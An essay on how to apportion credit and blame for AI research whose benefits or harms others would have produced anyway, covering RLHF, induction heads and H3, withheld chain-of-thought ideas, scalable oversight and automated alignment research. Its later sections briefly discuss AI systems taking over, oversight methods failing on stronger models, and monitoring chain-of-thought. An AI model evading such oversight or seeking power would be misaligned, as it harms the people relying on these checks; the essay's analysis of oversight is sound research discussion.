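In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it. Black waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it. A researcher whose work another group would have done has a weaker excuse than Jones, because the researcher could have refused.

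Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility for an act, and responsibility for the act's results is more controversial. Peter van Inwagen has argued that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. On that view, a researcher could be responsible for developing RLHF but not for its existence. Both views apply to praise as well as blame. If Jones had rescued a child while Black stood ready to force him, Jones would deserve as much praise as any other rescuer.

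### Blame when two people cause the same harm

Parfit changed his mind about how to explain wrongdoing in these cases. In 1984 he described two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes him die any sooner. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) points out that Parfit relied mainly on people's intuitions about such cases. *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) objected that he had assumed it is easy to assign responsibility for single acts when only the total effect of the set is known.

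Parfit withdrew the claim in his 1988 draft. He says there that the two gunmen together act wrongly, judged by the actual consequences, but that neither does so individually. Blame is a separate question that depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If each fired without knowing about the other, both attempted murder, even though one of the bullets was unnecessary. If they had agreed to fire together, each did wrong in making the agreement, because at that point neither the victim's death nor the other man's shot was certain.

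By this reasoning, someone who believed before ChatGPT that RLHF would probably not happen without them, as Habryka remembers some of its defenders claiming, knowingly risked causing the harm. Finding out later that others would have caused it does not excuse them. They also deserve praise for trying to provide the benefit.

People can also help create their own replacements. Geoffrey Irving, for example, could not reasonably cite DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow as evidence that his work at OpenAI had made no difference, because he led the Sparrow project as well.

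### Blame and praise for side effects

If blame depends on what people intended and foresaw, it may not follow the same rules as praise. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Everyone read about a company vice-president who proposes a new programme that will increase profits, and a chairman who approves it, saying that profit is all he cares about. Some people read that the programme would also harm the environment, and others that it would help it. In both versions, the chairman knows about this side effect and says he doesn't care about it at all.

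When the programme harmed the environment, 82 percent of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally when the programme helped. Knobe found similar results, 77 and 30 percent, with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether an order puts soldiers in the line of fire or takes them out of it. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

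People may be right to judge this way. *Explaining the Knobe effect* argues that the harmful chairman deserves blame because not caring about a harm is itself a fault, while the helpful chairman deserves no praise because he did not care about the benefit he brought about. If so, the gap between 4.8 and 1.4 is not a bias that careful people should correct.

Knobe's experiment fits a company better than the safety researchers. If a company had developed RLHF purely to sell chatbots, and alignment researchers had benefited by accident, Knobe's results suggest that people would give it little credit for that and a good deal of blame for speeding up AI. Christiano intended to help alignment. He also considered the acceleration and judged that the benefit outweighed it, so he was not indifferent to it. Knobe did not test a case like that. He also did not tell participants that another chairman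 would have made the same decision, so his results don't show how replaceability affects blame.

The symmetry claim is therefore about impact. It holds for counterfactual impact and for Shapley values, as long as the benefit and the harm were equally replaceable. Praise and blame need not be equal, because they also depend on motives, which have little to do with replaceability. A critic can say that an engineer at OpenAI had almost no effect on AI progress and was still wrong to help launch a product the engineer believed to be dangerous. An admirer can say that Christiano deserves praise for seriously trying to make AI safer, even if others would soon have developed RLHF. Both views are consistent with the symmetry claim as long as the critic doesn't also blame the engineer for weeks of lost time, and the admirer doesn't also credit Christiano with everything RLHF has done for safety.

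## Applying the reasoning to other alignment research

People argued about RLHF after the fact, but researchers more often need the argument beforehand, when deciding whether to start a project, publish a result or keep quiet about an idea. The same arithmetic applies to these decisions, and doing it in a fixed order makes it harder to claim credit for the benefits while excusing the harm.

1. Name the benefit and the harm. "Helps alignment" is too vague to estimate, so say who will be able to do what.
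2. Identify the likeliest replacement for each. Whoever would have caused the harm anyway may not have supplied the benefit.
3. Estimate how much later each replacement would have arrived.
4. Decide whether to judge a person, a laboratory or a community, and use the same choice for credit and blame.
5. Write the estimates down before anyone knows how the work turned out.

A written record would have settled part of the RLHF dispute, because Habryka had to rely on memory for what Christiano and others had told him over the previous two years. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recommends that people publicly state the beliefs a decision depends on, and say so if those beliefs later change or prove false. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic not advance capabilities, people could have responded much more easily when it began to. A record can also include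 checkable predictions, such as who else will publish something similar and when.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network reaches its answers by studying its internal parts. Anthropic researchers described one such part, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. The researchers argued that these heads account for much of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token (a word or part of a word) with its error on the 50th. They studied it partly for safety, because in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long input.

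Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this research to design a new kind of language model. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to compare each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length, but they were worse at language.

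To find out why, the team used two small tests from the induction-heads research. In one, the model reads a string of letters containing a special marker and has to recall the letter that followed it. In the other, it reads pairs of letters and numbers and has to recall the number paired with a given letter. Two earlier state-space designs scored 36 and 7 percent on the first test, while a model with attention scored 100 percent.

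The team then built H3, a layer that scored 100 percent on the first test and 99.8 percent on the second. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, and another can hold a token for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies signals together to control which tokens it stores and when it uses them. For example, if the letter *a* comes just before a 3, H3 stores the 3 and releases it when *a* appears again.

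It also did well on real text. The table gives the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer without using attention, and a version with two attention layers beat the Transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

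However, the hybrid owed little to induction heads. Gated State Spaces scored 7 percent on the induction-head test, barely better than guessing, yet with the same two attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. About four-fifths of the hybrid's advantage was therefore possible without H3. The team also drew on other work, citing a 2016 paper for the letters-and-numbers test and taking the multiplication from an existing technique called linear attention.

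Some researchers have given the interpretability work more credit than this. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan report in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that two capabilities papers cited induction heads as a core motivation, which their authors confirmed. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, quotes the team behind a successor, Hyena, as saying their work "would not have been possible without" several things, including interpretability research. But people are generous in acknowledgements, and a motivation is not necessarily a cause. A commenter under *a rocket interpretability analogy* also warns against judging a technique mainly by the paper that introduces it.

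According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, a newer method replaced H3's fixed mechanism within a year by letting the input determine what the model remembers. That method became known through Mamba, which Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, helped create. Companies have since released hybrids of Mamba and attention, including AI21's Jamba in 2024 and IBM's Granite 4.0 in 2025. The *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* post had called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, and a commenter there knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had survived as models grew. The hybrids make the commenter's judgement look too strong. But Transformers are still the usual choice among models with published designs, and the leading American companies do not publish theirs.

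Another commenter under the same post applied the symmetry to interpretability. People defend it by pointing out that it has almost never led to lasting gains in capability, the commenter wrote, but it has led to just as few gains in alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the two go together, because interpretability may still be too far behind the best models to be useful for either purpose. The commenter expected the harm to outweigh the benefit, since capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. Someone questioned this in a reply, arguing that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could help enormously. That is a reason to think more of the harm than of the benefit would have happened anyway.

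This argument seems right for the Anthropic team. Few people outside the company were doing such work on language models in 2022. Without the team, the understanding would probably have come a year or more later, so they deserve most of the credit for what it has done for safety, which so far isn't much. They deserve very little blame, because other researchers had most of what they needed to build the hybrids. They would deserve more blame if a leading model turned out to depend on H3's descendants and its designers said they would not have found the idea without the two tests, and more credit if someone used knowledge of induction heads to catch a model behaving dangerously.

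Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky results only to a few trusted people at first. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers they consulted, thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Ngo told them that nearly all interpretability research should be published.

### Ideas that researchers kept to themselves

Some people have kept quiet about ideas that would have made AI more capable. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for experiments with language models, knew about *chain-of-thought prompting* more than a year before it became mainstream. In this technique, a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which helps it solve problems that take several steps. As Ngo understands it, Janus did not publicise the technique widely for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague kept quiet about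 similar ideas in early 2023.

Holding back prevents as much net harm as going ahead would have caused. In the earlier example with an 80 percent chance of replacement, going ahead scored −0.4, so holding back scores +0.4. A researcher who claims to have prevented all 12 units of harm ignores both the chance that someone else would have done the work and the work's 10 units of benefit.

Chain-of-thought has a real benefit for safety, because it produces readable text that roughly narrates an AI system's thoughts, and people can monitor that text for signs of trouble. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues that AI safety could be in a much worse state than it is, and one of his examples is a world in which AI systems did not produce such text. Anyone who delayed chain-of-thought may also have delayed research on how to monitor it.

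The delay was probably short. Google researchers published a method that gave models a "scratchpad" in November 2021, and a better-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. If Janus could have publicised the idea a year earlier, and there was a 1 in 10 chance that anyone with influence would have acted on it, then staying silent delayed it by about five weeks on average. It would have delayed powerful AI by much less, since this was one technique among many.

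Kulveit's group has a weaker claim. By the time of its retreat, both Google papers had been public for about a year. The group also discussed harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. But Auto-GPT, an open-source harness that ran GPT-4 in a loop, came out in March 2023 and quickly became popular. The group may have known more, but its silence on these points probably delayed progress by weeks at most.

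A member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team gives a similar account in the comments under *What just happened?*. The commenter had argued hard that EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, should not publicise chain-of-thought widely, but now doubts that this made a difference and isn't sure about doing it again.

Restraint can also shift influence from one lab to another. One commenter thinks that if Anthropic had not held Claude back before ChatGPT, it might now be the chatbot that everybody's grandmother uses, and politicians might take the company more seriously. Another wishes that Anthropic had gone first. If they are right, Anthropic gave up influence, and OpenAI caused the harm within months anyway. Someone who trusts Anthropic no more than OpenAI won't see that lost influence as a drawback.

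Claims to have held back are hard to check. One commenter pointed out that "anyone can claim to have not done stuff". Another said it is usually impossible to tell people who chose not to join an AI company from people who could not have got a job there.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Ngo had contrasted Janus with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim. The delay may well have mattered more than Janus's silence, because a paper from OpenAI was certain to be read.

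One commenter suggested posting a *hash* of each withheld idea, which is a short code computed from the text describing it. The hash reveals nothing about the text, but once the author publishes the text, anyone can confirm that the two match. Another commenter had considered doing this but found that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something you have decided not to pursue. A hash also doesn't show that anyone would have listened. And a person could post a hundred hashes and reveal only the idea that turned out to be right, so the community would have to ask to see all hundred ideas.

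The commenter who joked about not doing stuff proposed the simpler approach of giving people negative credit for harmful work, much as governments tax pollution. Someone who held back from such work would then have more credit than someone who did it, without having to prove anything. The community would still have to estimate how much harm the work did and how likely it was that someone else would have done it anyway.

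Ngo thinks communities should reward restraint anyway. He expects groups that give credit for steps not taken, or that notice when people turn down job offers, to be far more effective in the long run, even if this keeps them smaller. This is sensible if the reward is for character. Kulveit's group lost people and money by its choice, although its funding has improved since 2026. Someone who accepts such losses is probably easier to trust with the next decision. But the group's effect on AI progress was still close to nothing.

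Janus therefore deserves a little credit for impact, minus the value of any safety research the delay prevented. Kulveit's group deserves almost no credit, and neither deserves blame. The verdict on Janus would change if evidence emerged that a laboratory had been ready to use chain-of-thought in 2020 or 2021 but hadn't thought of it. The verdict on Kulveit's group would change if a dated record showed that the group had an idea nobody else published for years.

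### Overseeing work that is hard to check

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to check, such as business plans or research. Debate and iterated amplification are examples. Ngo wrote in 2026 that scalable oversight might be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of the research to be good enough to create important training data for current models, but not good enough to oversee much more capable ones reliably. If so, it will improve companies' products without giving alignment researchers the reliable oversight they wanted.

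He thinks this has already happened once, because the better methods RLHF was meant to lead to mostly never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on the subject at OpenAI, and neither went very far. He says Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

Marks has the most reason to answer, since his team at Anthropic does this work. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and agrees that if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does. He isn't convinced that they did. He thinks the world could easily have ended up with AI systems that are excellent at making money but useless for investigating how AI systems behave or for helping to align them, because the last two tasks are hard to check.

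His own plan depends on them. Each generation of AI systems has to both refrain from taking over and help make the next generation safe. Much of that help will be fuzzy work, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately. Ngo replied that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He would prefer to ask whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain by using them.

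The harm in this case could easily happen without the alignment researchers. Any company that sells AI for office work needs a way to score that work, and would pay for one even if it had no alignment team. Marks says that applied alignment work often "funges with capabilities work", by which he means that a company can reassign researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety to do it. This reduces the blame for the work itself but adds another harm. If Anthropic would otherwise have moved someone from capabilities research to do the job, a safety researcher who does it frees that person to keep working on capabilities.

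How much of the benefit would happen anyway depends on the method. Companies will develop ways to supervise today's models for their own reasons, but they have much less reason to develop ways to supervise models far more capable than people until such models exist. If 90 percent of both the harm and the benefit would happen anyway, the research does net good only if its total benefit is greater than its total harm. If 90 percent of the harm but only half the benefit would happen anyway, the total benefit only has to be more than a fifth of the total harm.

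Marks says he can check his own motives by asking how he would feel if his research were published. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, and that this may be a bad sign. Some of his unpublished work is too routine to write up, some would reveal details of Anthropic's training, and some makes models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues before publishing it. Unpublished methods can make only one company's models safer.

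On current evidence, the researchers deserve little credit or blame for methods that work only on today's models, because companies would have developed them soon anyway. They would deserve a great deal of credit for methods that still worked on much stronger models, but nobody has shown that they have one. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the work of each new generation of models and seeing whether methods developed on the previous generation still catch them. They should record their predictions now. If the methods keep failing, Ngo will have been right about the benefit, but if they keep working, the case for Marks's research will be much stronger than the case for RLHF ever was.

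### Work that AI may soon do

The most likely replacement for a researcher may soon be an AI system. Some people use this to argue against research on *s-risks* (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). They say that if alignment goes well, aligned AI systems can do that research later, and if it goes badly, we have little hope of influencing the future anyway. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason should discount alignment research too, because OpenAI's alignment team and, in part, Anthropic also plan to hand alignment research to AI systems.

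The post gives two assumptions under which the discount would be large. One is that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate is not very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful products. The other is that people could get help with the harder tasks from AI systems that only make predictions and do not pursue goals, with little risk of those systems taking over. If both are true, AI systems will make a lot of today's alignment research obsolete.

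People still have reasons to do some alignment research now. They need practice to recognise good alignment research when an AI system produces it, and their own work can serve as training data. Working on the problem also shows how hard it is, which helps people decide whether to deploy such systems. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes could carry through to the end. The post argues that all these reasons also apply, to some extent, to s-risk research.

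That demand for consistency is fair, but it doesn't require discounting alignment and s-risk research equally. The first AIs that do research have to be made trustworthy before anyone can rely on their work, so that part of alignment can't be left to them. Much s-risk research could wait until afterwards, though perhaps not all of it. The post accepts that alignment research is probably more likely to make a difference overall, but says people overstate the gap. One reader replied, "I do in fact discount the counterfactual value of alignment for exactly this reason".

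The discount applies to harm as well. Suppose someone publishes an idea at the end of 2026. Without AI, other people would have found it by the end of 2029, but AI systems would have found it by the end of 2027. Publishing the idea then brings its benefit and harm forward by one year instead of three. A researcher who expects AI to take over alignment research soon can therefore claim less credit for current work, but also deserves less blame if that work also advances AI capabilities.

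The exception is work that makes AI systems better at research, because it lets them replace people sooner. Ngo thinks making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He suggests that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes. The OpenAI researcher who had wanted to keep chain-of-thought quiet also thinks the case for making models better at conceptual research is very weak, and wants people to stop.

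Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, says in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automating alignment research is an especially important use of AI. Whether the people who build these systems deserve credit or blame depends mostly on how separate the skills for alignment research are from those for capabilities research. If a model gets much better at alignment research but only slightly better at capabilities research, its developers will have done something that companies had little reason to do themselves. If it improves equally at both, companies would soon have built much the same system anyway, and its developers will share the credit and the blame for making it arrive sooner.
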